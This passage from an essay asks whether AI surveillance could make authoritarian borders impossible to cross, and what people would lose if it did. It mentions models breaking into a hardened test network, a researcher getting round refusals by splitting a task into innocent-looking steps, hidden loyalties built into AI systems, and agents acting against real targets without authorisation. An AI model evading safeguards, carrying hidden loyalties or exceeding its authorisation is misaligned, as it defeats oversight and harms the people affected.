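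Amodei imagines a much more powerful system, a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could follow every citizen and would make a fence almost unnecessary. But he acknowledges that the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous, and his argument concerns AI well beyond today's. Drones have achieved less at actual borders. Ukraine had drones when nearly half of the recorded attempts by men to leave were succeeding, although its forces were also fighting an invasion.

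A state could get close to zero escapes without perfect equipment anywhere, because improvements at successive barriers multiply. In the army study, 19.6 percent of people got past the restricted zone and 23.6 percent of those crossed the border, so 4.6 percent escaped. If AI cut both rates to a tenth, the escape rate would fall a hundredfold, to 0.046 percent. About two of the study's 4,956 people would have escaped instead of 229.

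This estimate assumes that the two layers fail independently, meaning that whatever gets a person past the restricted zone doesn't also help at the fence. That was never quite true, since well-prepared people were more likely to get past both. But in the 1970s policemen and villagers watched the zone, while soldiers and alarm wires guarded the border strip, so a villager's failure to notice a stranger had no effect on the signal fence.

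An AI-run border might use the same recognition software, the same network and the same list of approved residents in both places. A person whom the software overlooked on the road would then probably be overlooked at the fence as well. The effect on the estimate is large:

| Assumption | Past the restricted zone | Across the border |
|---|---|---|
| East German record, 1974–79 | 972 | 229 |
| Both layers leak a tenth as much and fail independently | 97 | 2 |
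| One in ten of those past the zone got there through a fault that also opens the fence | 97 | 12 |
| All of them did | 97 | 97 |

The last row is an extreme case, because a fence is still a physical obstacle when its alarm is off. The row above it is quite plausible and has five times as many escapes as the independent estimate. Shared software can also fail everywhere at once, as Gaza's barrier did when Hamas attacked its communications.

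A government could buy its border systems from several suppliers, since different software would be less likely to share the same faults. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, recommends using several suppliers for military AI, though its aim is to stop one person from seizing power. At a border, this approach would cost more and require more technicians, all of whom the ruler would have to trust.

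### Being accepted abroad

AI gives the home state the least control over people who have already crossed the border, because another government decides what happens to them. It helps mainly if that government cooperates. China's facial-recognition cameras already make the journey harder for North Koreans, and two friendly states could share a list of wanted faces as easily as Russia and Belarus seem to share exit bans.

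AI could also make it more dangerous for refugees to describe what they saw. Witnesses often speak under false names to protect their families. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. There is less published material to match against a refugee's testimony than against a scientist's account of their work, but a secret police force would have its own files on everyone who was missing.

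Governments also pursue critics abroad. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the official called "cyber special operations", and so revealed a worldwide campaign to harass and silence critics of China. People may be less willing to risk leaving if the state can still reach them or their parents afterwards.

### Machine guards and human guards

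Amodei argues that autocracies have so far been limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because many people refuse to do certain things. Border guards have often disobeyed orders. Jürgen Lange let his superior escape and then fled himself, and officers in Eritrea and soldiers in North Korea sold passage for years. Cameras cannot take bribes, help relatives cross or flee, and they work equally well at any hour. Replacing the guards would therefore remove what was probably the largest gap in border controls in Eritrea and North Korea.

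People would still have to install the machines, repair them and give them orders. North Korea would need about 19,500 soldiers to keep its new guard posts occupied in the areas that Human Rights Watch studied. If machines did 99 percent of that work, 195 people would remain. The secret police could watch 195 people closely and keep their families at home. But one of them might be able to switch off the machines across a whole district, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to pay for that. A bribed soldier in one of today's huts can offer a smuggler only about 50 metres of fence for a few minutes. Automation would probably reduce the number of disloyal insiders but allow each of them to do much more damage.

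Some of the technicians and engineers who ran the system would also want to leave. A technician who knew which cameras were broken would have the same advantage East Germany's border guards had, and an engineer sent abroad to buy parts could stay there.

Automation would also expose the ruler to a new danger. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on many people, which spreads power around, and that machines loyal to one person would end that dependence. But that person might not be the ruler, because whoever built the machines could give them a hidden loyalty that tests did not reveal. A whole AI workforce can descend from a few systems, so one act of sabotage could spread through all of it. A dictator who feared a coup might therefore divide control of the border among rival agencies or require human approval for important actions, but both precautions would bring back some of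 the people he had hoped to remove.

### Hackers, foreign helpers and trade

A border that runs on software can also be attacked through software. The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the abilities of advanced AI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against attack. AISI's earlier simulated networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. The models began with a computer connected to the network but no login to the company's systems, and they had to obtain the scrambled password of the research department's chief administrator account.

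Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The models formed theories about how the network worked, tested them and built their own tools. In April 2026, the institute had only just seen a model break into a small, weakly defended network.

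A professional smuggler could easily afford $168, but a real border's network would be harder to break into. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test's limits. The institute had turned off the models' own safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One important Windows defence was switched off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The results are good evidence that hardening a network is no longer enough by itself, but much weaker evidence that AI could break into a network that a capable security team defends around the clock with its own AI.

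An attacker who gained access to a network would still have to understand the border system, blind part of it without alerting anyone, and tell people inside the country when and where to go. Those people would have to be nearby already, in a zone full of cameras, and the state might be reading their messages. An attack could more easily help one well-connected family escape than help thousands.

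The attackers might get help from abroad, since Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. He also thinks that only comparably powerful AI can counter a dictator's AI. If he is right, such help would work only while free countries roughly kept pace in AI. They would also have to want to help, and they might be less willing than West Germany, whose interest in East Germans was unusually strong.

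Trade would also leave openings. A country that imports grain and machinery has ships, lorries and foreign crews coming and going, and people have long hidden in cargo to cross borders. AI could inspect far more cargo than customs officers can, and driverless vehicles would remove the drivers who might agree to smuggle people out. But the state would still have to search everything that left. North Korea avoided much of this problem by cutting its trade almost to nothing, but its people went hungry.

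### Whether AI systems would refuse

Human guards have sometimes refused to shoot, and some AI models refuse harmful requests. The Chinese official in the CyberScoop report asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but weeks later the official made requests indicating that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

An AI model's refusal to help is a weak protection at a border, partly because much of the work looks harmless when divided into small tasks. A request to say whether a picture contains a person could come from a border force or a wildlife park. Lermen and colleagues describe how another researcher got round a model's safeguards this way, by splitting the identification of anonymous scientists into innocent-looking steps.

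A government can also choose a model that won't refuse, since some developers publish models that anyone can download and retrain. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Recognising people on video is less demanding than breaking into networks, so a border force would not need the best model available.

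Forethought expects that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. But in a closed state, leaving is illegal, so a model trained only to obey local law would help enforce the exit ban. It would refuse only if its developers had also trained it to respect the right to leave, and if the government had been unable to train this out.

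AI systems might also disobey for reasons unrelated to conscience. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. It also found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A ruler therefore cannot assume that AI guards will always follow orders. This gives people trying to leave little hope, because a guard that ignores its instructions is as likely to harm them as to let them through.

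### When machines do the work

AI could also change whether a government wants to keep its people from leaving. East Germany built its Wall largely to keep its workers, and Eritrea holds its young people because conscripts are cheap. Forethought considers a future in which AI and robots can replace most workers, and cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1. A government would then lose little when a doctor or bricklayer left. It would still have to feed and house people who produced nothing it needed, and might save money by letting them leave.

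East Germany's government readily let pensioners leave, which is a small precedent for a state letting out people whose labor it doesn't need. If machines did nearly all the work, most of the population would be in that position.

Other motives for keeping people in would remain. A government hiding a famine or a prison camp would still fear witnesses. One that used relatives to silence exiles would still need those relatives at home, and one that sold prisoners, as East Germany did, could still make money from them. Cruelty is harder to document as a motive, because governments always offer another reason. But a ruler who enjoys having power over people, or wants to punish a group he hates, would still want to stop them from leaving.

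Automation therefore makes a border cheaper to close, but it also weakens one of the main reasons for closing it, which is to keep workers in. Governments that mostly want labour might open their borders. Those that kept them closed would be the ones that want to hide something or punish someone, and they would also be the least willing to tolerate a few escapes.

People who got out would still need a country to admit them. If machines had replaced workers in the receiving countries too, those countries would have less economic reason to take anyone. West Germany accepted East Germans out of national feeling as well as for their labour, but most refugees have no such tie to the country they reach.

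### Almost closed and fully closed

Two escapes among the 4,956 people in the army study would mean about one every two and a half years. If attempts continued at the same rate, roughly two years in three would have no escapes, and about 15 people would escape over 40 years. The total would probably be lower, since hardly anyone would try with odds of about one in 2,000.

That border is practically sealed for someone who wants to leave, and it would also satisfy a ruler who needs workers. The few escapes still matter to a ruler who wants to hide something such as a prison camp, because 15 people over 40 years are enough to tell other countries about it.

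Nothing in the evidence suggests that AI could reduce those 15 to zero and keep the number there. Every detection rate measured at a real border is below 100 percent, and a state would have to stop everyone on every route, including its own diplomats, sailors and technicians. North Korea has come closest, mostly with older methods, and about four people still crossed directly into the South in a year. AI is more likely to let other governments reach North Korea's level with fewer soldiers and without giving up most of their trade.

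China could build such a system with its own technology. Poorer governments would depend on others, at least for now. Amodei notes that North Korea has no significant AI industry. But *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that widely available language models can write code and describe how to design systems, so a government needs fewer engineers. A friendly government could also supply the whole system, but it would then know how to switch it off.

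A state cannot by itself stop escapees from finding refuge abroad, the last stage of leaving, because it doesn't control other countries. If every country within reach returned every escapee, nobody would get away for good, even if the fence worked badly. Finland agreed to hand back Soviet citizens, and some still got away only because they could walk on to Sweden.

Amodei warns that the world could divide into autocratic spheres, each using AI to repress its own people. Someone who crossed from one to another would still be in a closed state. Even then, rivals might take in each other's defectors for their secrets or propaganda value, as both sides did in the Cold War, which could let a few people get out. They would lose this chance if the rivals agreed to return each other's escapees, or if a single government ruled everywhere.

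## What people lose when nobody can leave

If nobody could cross a border, the people who would have escaped would lose the most. Those who would have stayed would lose witnesses abroad, and perhaps also some bargaining power and a restraint on their rulers. The evidence that emigration brings these benefits is uneven, and some research suggests that it can help a dictator survive.

### Refuge and testimony

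The best evidence that escape protects people is the treatment of those who are sent back. In 2014, the UN inquiry on North Korea found that people China returned faced torture, imprisonment and sometimes execution, and that officials forced some pregnant women to have abortions. But escape can also harm the relatives left behind, whom governments often punish.

The same inquiry shows how much outsiders depend on escapees for information. North Korea refused to let the investigators in, so they held public hearings abroad with about 80 witnesses and experts and interviewed over 240 people in confidence. Most of what they learned about life in the political prison camps came from people who had got out. Satellite images could confirm that the camps existed, but not what the guards did inside them.

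Escapees can be wrong, and they are not a random sample of the population. In January 2015 Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known camp survivor, admitted that parts of his story were inaccurate, and North Korea used this to attack the whole inquiry. The main findings held up because many other people had given similar accounts. If only one person escaped every few years, investigators would still have witnesses but would find it much harder to check their accounts.

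Testimony from refugees does not guarantee help. After the inquiry, the UN General Assembly encouraged the Security Council to consider referring the case to the International Criminal Court, but the Council never referred it. In the 1930s, refugees from Soviet Ukraine described the famine to governments that did not want to hear about it.

Some information would still get past a sealed border. Human Rights Watch learned how the Xinjiang police worked by reverse-engineering their app, and some North Koreans still manage to make short phone calls abroad. But a government that closed its border with AI could also use it to monitor calls and guard its files.

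### Does the fear of losing people restrain rulers?

In 1778 the French economist Turgot predicted that the chance to escape to America would force European governments to be "just and enlightened". *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) tests this idea by comparing Ireland and East Germany, which both lost many people in the 1950s. Ireland was losing about 15 of every 1,000 residents a year, mostly to Britain. Emigration became an election issue there, and in 1958 the country adopted an economic plan meant to give people a reason to stay, whereas East Germany built the Berlin Wall to stop people from leaving.

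Irish emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman notes that Britain's own economic troubles may have been partly responsible. Still, the comparison shows that a government afraid of losing people can either improve their lives or lock them in. *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners* (2020), a study based on East Germany's secret prisoner database, found that the government jailed more people for trying to cross the border as economic opportunities in West Germany improved.

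According to CDDRL's *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law*, a research summary from Stanford, 79 percent of autocracies restrict emigration, compared with 4 percent of democracies. A ruler's fear of losing people therefore protects them mainly when he cannot easily stop them from leaving, or when voters can punish him for trying. AI would weaken this protection by making it easier to stop them.

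### Leaving or protesting

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman described the relationship between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). One of his examples was a failing public school. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people most likely to complain, and its managers may even welcome this. Emigration can do the same to a country. But Hirschman also thought a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave.

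Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, shows how both effects can be true, although they seem to contradict each other. In his model, a ruler and the people divide what the country produces. If the people are unorganised, the ruler gives them only as much as they would have after leaving. If they organise, they also get half of the surplus, which is what the two sides together would lose if the people left.

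Suppose the country produces 100 units, and the ruler would keep only 20 if everyone left. The table compares a border people can cross, where leaving is worth 30 units to them, with a closed border, where leaving is worth nothing.

| | Border people can cross | Closed border |
|---|---|---|
| What unorganised people get | 30 | 0 |
| Surplus from staying | 50 | 80 |
| What organised people get | 55 | 40 |
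| Gain from organising | 25 | 40 |

Suppose organising imposes a burden of 30 units in time and danger. At the open border it isn't worth it, so people stay quiet and get 30. At the closed border they organise and get 40, which leaves them 10 after subtracting the burden. Closing the border has made them more rebellious but left them worse off. If surveillance then raises the burden above 40, they will give up and get nothing.

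The model is simple and treats everyone as identical and fully informed. If leaving is impossible, organised people have to threaten something else, such as a strike or a revolt. But the model explains why Gehlbach concludes that rulers always want to suppress protest, while they may or may not want to stop people from leaving. An open border forces the ruler to make concessions, but it also makes people less likely to organise. A ruler whose surveillance already prevents protest doesn't need an open border to discourage organising, so he has less reason to let anyone leave.

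### What changed in 1989

For most of East Germany's history, exit (leaving) tended to weaken voice (protest), as Hirschman had expected in 1970. Leaving was more attractive than in other communist countries because West Germany was next door, and few people protested openly after the failed uprising of 1953. But in 1989, mass flight and mass demonstrations grew together. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that the pattern was more complex than most earlier studies had found.

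One of his explanations was that the flight through neighbouring countries showed everyone that the government was losing its authority. Departures also provoked people who felt attached to the country and wanted to stay. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists in Leipzig later told Hirschman that the second slogan could also mean "You won't get rid of us".

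In 2003, the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim statistically compared the number of people leaving different parts of East Germany with the amount of protest there. Gehlbach reports that they found an inverted U at the level of counties or municipalities. More departures went with more protest up to a point, beyond which they went with less.

An invented example of three towns, each with 1,000 people who dislike the government, shows how this can happen. In the first, nobody leaves, everyone assumes that protest is hopeless, and 50 people march. In the second, 200 leave, which encourages a quarter of the remaining 800, or 200 people, to march. In the third, 800 leave, so only 100 people march even if half of those left behind join in.

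Pfaff and Kim's result is good evidence that the effect of emigration depends on its size. It is weaker evidence that emigration caused the protests, because the same local grievances could have led people both to leave and to march. The result also comes from a few months when the Soviet Union had stopped propping up its allies. In his later book, *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff argues that the departures gave protesters a focal point, an event that let many people act at the same time without a central organisation.

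Contact with outsiders also seems to have contributed to protest. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, but it kept tighter restrictions in some districts. Stegmann (2018) compared places on either side of the boundaries between more and less restricted districts. Districts with fewer restrictions received more visitors and had more protest during the transition to democracy. A state that closes its border to its own people can still admit tourists, as North Korea has, but it usually keeps them away from ordinary citizens.

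### Does emigration keep dictators in power?

Some evidence suggests that emigration helped East Germany's rulers before 1989. An earlier version of Lueders's *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* found that the wave of departures after the 1983 reform reduced participation in the 1989 revolution. Growing demand to leave offset only part of this effect.

Losing opponents may also have effects much later. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice* found that places with unusually high emigration between 1848 and 1854 later gave a larger share of their votes to the Nazis. Where the emigration rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), the Nazi vote share tended to be 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. This link across some eighty years is modest, and other lasting differences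 between those places could explain part of it.

Emigration can also make rulers less afraid of reform. In the 19th century, many of Europe's socialists and anarchists emigrated to America, and several European governments extended the right to vote during the same period. Hirschman suggested in 1978 that the radicals' absence may have made it seem safer to give more rights to those who stayed.

Historians and economists disagree about whether exit helps rulers. Tietzel and Weber (1994) argue in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall* that Eastern European governments could not have suppressed opposition effectively without banning exit. Most autocracies restrict emigration, which suggests that their leaders see some danger in it, though they may worry more about losing workers than about protest.

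The objection is strongest where protest has a real chance of success. If surveillance can identify organisers before they meet, keeping critics in the country increases the number of prisoners rather than strengthening the opposition. Mueller points out in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. Even where emigration does weaken the opposition, that is a poor reason to trap people in danger, because nobody has a duty to stay and be tortured for the sake of a future revolution.

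### People who could never have left

A different objection is that open borders do little for most victims. Prisoners, young children, the very ill, and poor people who live far from the border can seldom escape.

Refuge mainly benefits the people who leave, but those who stay can benefit too. North Korean escapees sent money home and told their families about life outside. Adam Martin's *Spillovers from Voice and Exit* compares exit to a network good such as the telephone, which becomes more valuable as more people have one. Neighbours who have already left make it easier for others to follow, because they know the route and can help at the other end.

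Those who stay may also have some power. Kopstein argues in *Workers' Resistance and the Demise of East Germany* that everyday resistance by workers wore the state down over four decades. That power depended on the state needing their labour, so it would shrink if machines did the work.

None of this helps much in a prison camp. A ruler does not treat prisoners better for fear that they will emigrate, and a strike gives them no leverage if he doesn't need their work. But a prisoner who escapes can tell people outside about the camp, and they may act on the news.

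### Could totalitarian rule become permanent?

Most totalitarian governments have lasted a few decades at most. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2005, called this the best thing one can say about them. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) considers whether a future one could last much longer. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Econlib (2008) quotes both this estimate and his warning that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes could help bring about something worse.

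80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, describes three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: war, resistance at home, and change after a leader's death. AI could weaken all three. It could give one state an overwhelming military advantage and find opponents before they organised. A dictator could also put an AI system in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue his goals after he died. Digital error correction, which detects and repairs changes in stored data, could help keep those goals the same for centuries.

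Newer work, such as Forethought's 2025 report on coups, focuses more on the people a dictator needs. If loyal machines replaced them, fewer people could overthrow him later.

Stopping emigration would weaken at least two of the three forces. Foreign governments would have fewer defectors to tell them what was happening, and the opposition would lose its exiles and the kind of encouragement that departures gave protesters in 1989. Closing the border would probably matter less after a leader's death, when successors can choose to change course.

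Stopping people from leaving is not enough to make a regime permanent. Albania kept its people in for more than four decades, and its communist government still fell. A regime can also last a long time without stopping every escape. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and for about twenty of those years many people escaped across the border. The larger effect of closing the border is on the people inside, because a dictatorship that lasts for centuries is much worse if nobody can ever get away from it.

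A world government would make emigration impossible even without a fence, because there would be nowhere else to go. It would also have no foreign enemies. 80,000 Hours shares Caplan's concern about this, but thinks the world may still need strong international institutions to manage other dangers, and is unsure how to weigh that need against the risk.

### How likely is it?

80,000 Hours puts the chance of lasting totalitarian rule over roughly the next century below 1 percent. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, which has the same author as the 80,000 Hours overview, gives a personal estimate of "much less than 1%". Caplan's estimate is 5 percent over a thousand years, or about 0.5 percent per century if the risk is spread evenly (1 − 0.95^0.1 ≈ 0.005). Caplan and 80,000 Hours define lasting totalitarian rule differently, so the agreement between their estimates could be a coincidence.

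It is reasonable to doubt that anyone could establish a permanent dictatorship. A would-be dictator has to gain control of a great power or the whole world, solve unsolved technical problems, and defeat everyone who sees what he is doing. Technology can also help his opponents communicate. 80,000 Hours gives a dictator who has the means and tries only a 5 percent chance of success, partly because it expects other countries to resist. The AI systems of 2026 sometimes act against their instructions, which suggests that a dictator might not be able to rely on one to carry out his wishes for a thousand years.

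However, these numbers are guesses multiplied together, and both estimates predate the AI systems of 2026. The estimates also concern permanent rule over much or all of the world. Even without such rule, a single country could become nearly impossible to leave for thirty or forty years, which would be a large part of life for most people inside it.

### A ruler who wants people to suffer

Most of the ways exit restrains a ruler depend on his wanting something from his people. In Gehlbach's model, the ruler makes concessions because he would lose if people left. A ruler who wants people's labour has a reason to keep them healthy, and one who wants money may sell them their freedom. But a ruler who wants people to suffer, out of hatred or enjoyment, would defeat his purpose by treating them better, so he would respond to the threat of escape by tightening the border.

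Escape matters most under a totalitarian ruler because it doesn't require his consent. Someone who gets out no longer depends on his interests, his mood or his successor. If escape is impossible, a victim's suffering can continue until they die or the regime falls. AI could make the regime last longer and replace guards who might have shown mercy.

A small gap in the border would not save many people in time. If 5 percent of the population escaped each year, half would be gone in about 14 years. At the rate of North Korea's peak year, when fewer than one person in 8,000 reached the South, that would take more than 5,500 years. For nearly everyone still inside, the main hope such a small gap offers is that an escaped witness persuades another country to intervene.

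Foreign intervention has ended extreme cruelty before. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years, until Vietnam invaded and drove them from power. Vietnam acted largely because the Khmer Rouge had attacked its territory, so the invasion is not evidence that testimony brings rescue. It does show how much the victims depended on a stronger country outside, which would not exist under a cruel world government.

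### What could keep a way out open

The best-supported measure is for other countries to admit people who escape. West Germany gave East Germans citizenship, South Korea does the same for North Koreans, and Austria took in most of the people who fled Hungary in 1956. Governments can do this without the closed state's agreement, but their willingness often depends on shared nationality or Cold War politics.

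Bans on forced return have a mixed record. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids sending refugees back to persecution. China joined it in 1982 but still returns North Koreans, saying they are illegal economic migrants. Where courts are independent, lawyers and judges can use a treaty to stop a deportation. Elsewhere, other governments have to penalize the state for returning people, for example through trade or diplomacy. There is only weak evidence that they can do this to a country as powerful as China.

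Limits on selling surveillance technology have the least evidence behind them. In 2019 the United States put Hikvision and other Chinese camera and AI companies on a trade blacklist over repression in Xinjiang, but China could make most of what it needed. Export limits are not known to have reopened any closed border. They could do more to slow a poor dictatorship that has to buy its system abroad, but only if all the main suppliers took part. Software that anyone can download is hard to restrict, so limits on sensors, drones and technical support are more likely to work.

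Agreements on a right to leave have helped when they came with pressure or rewards. After East Germany signed the Helsinki Accords, more of its citizens applied to go, although officials jailed many of them for it. The Soviet leadership stopped collecting its education tax on emigrants when American trade benefits were at stake. North Korea has been bound since 1981 by Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which includes the right to leave, but has not honored it in practice. A new agreement against using AI to trap people would also be hard to verify, because the same cameras and databases catch ordinary criminals, so inspectors would have to check whether people could actually get passports and use them.
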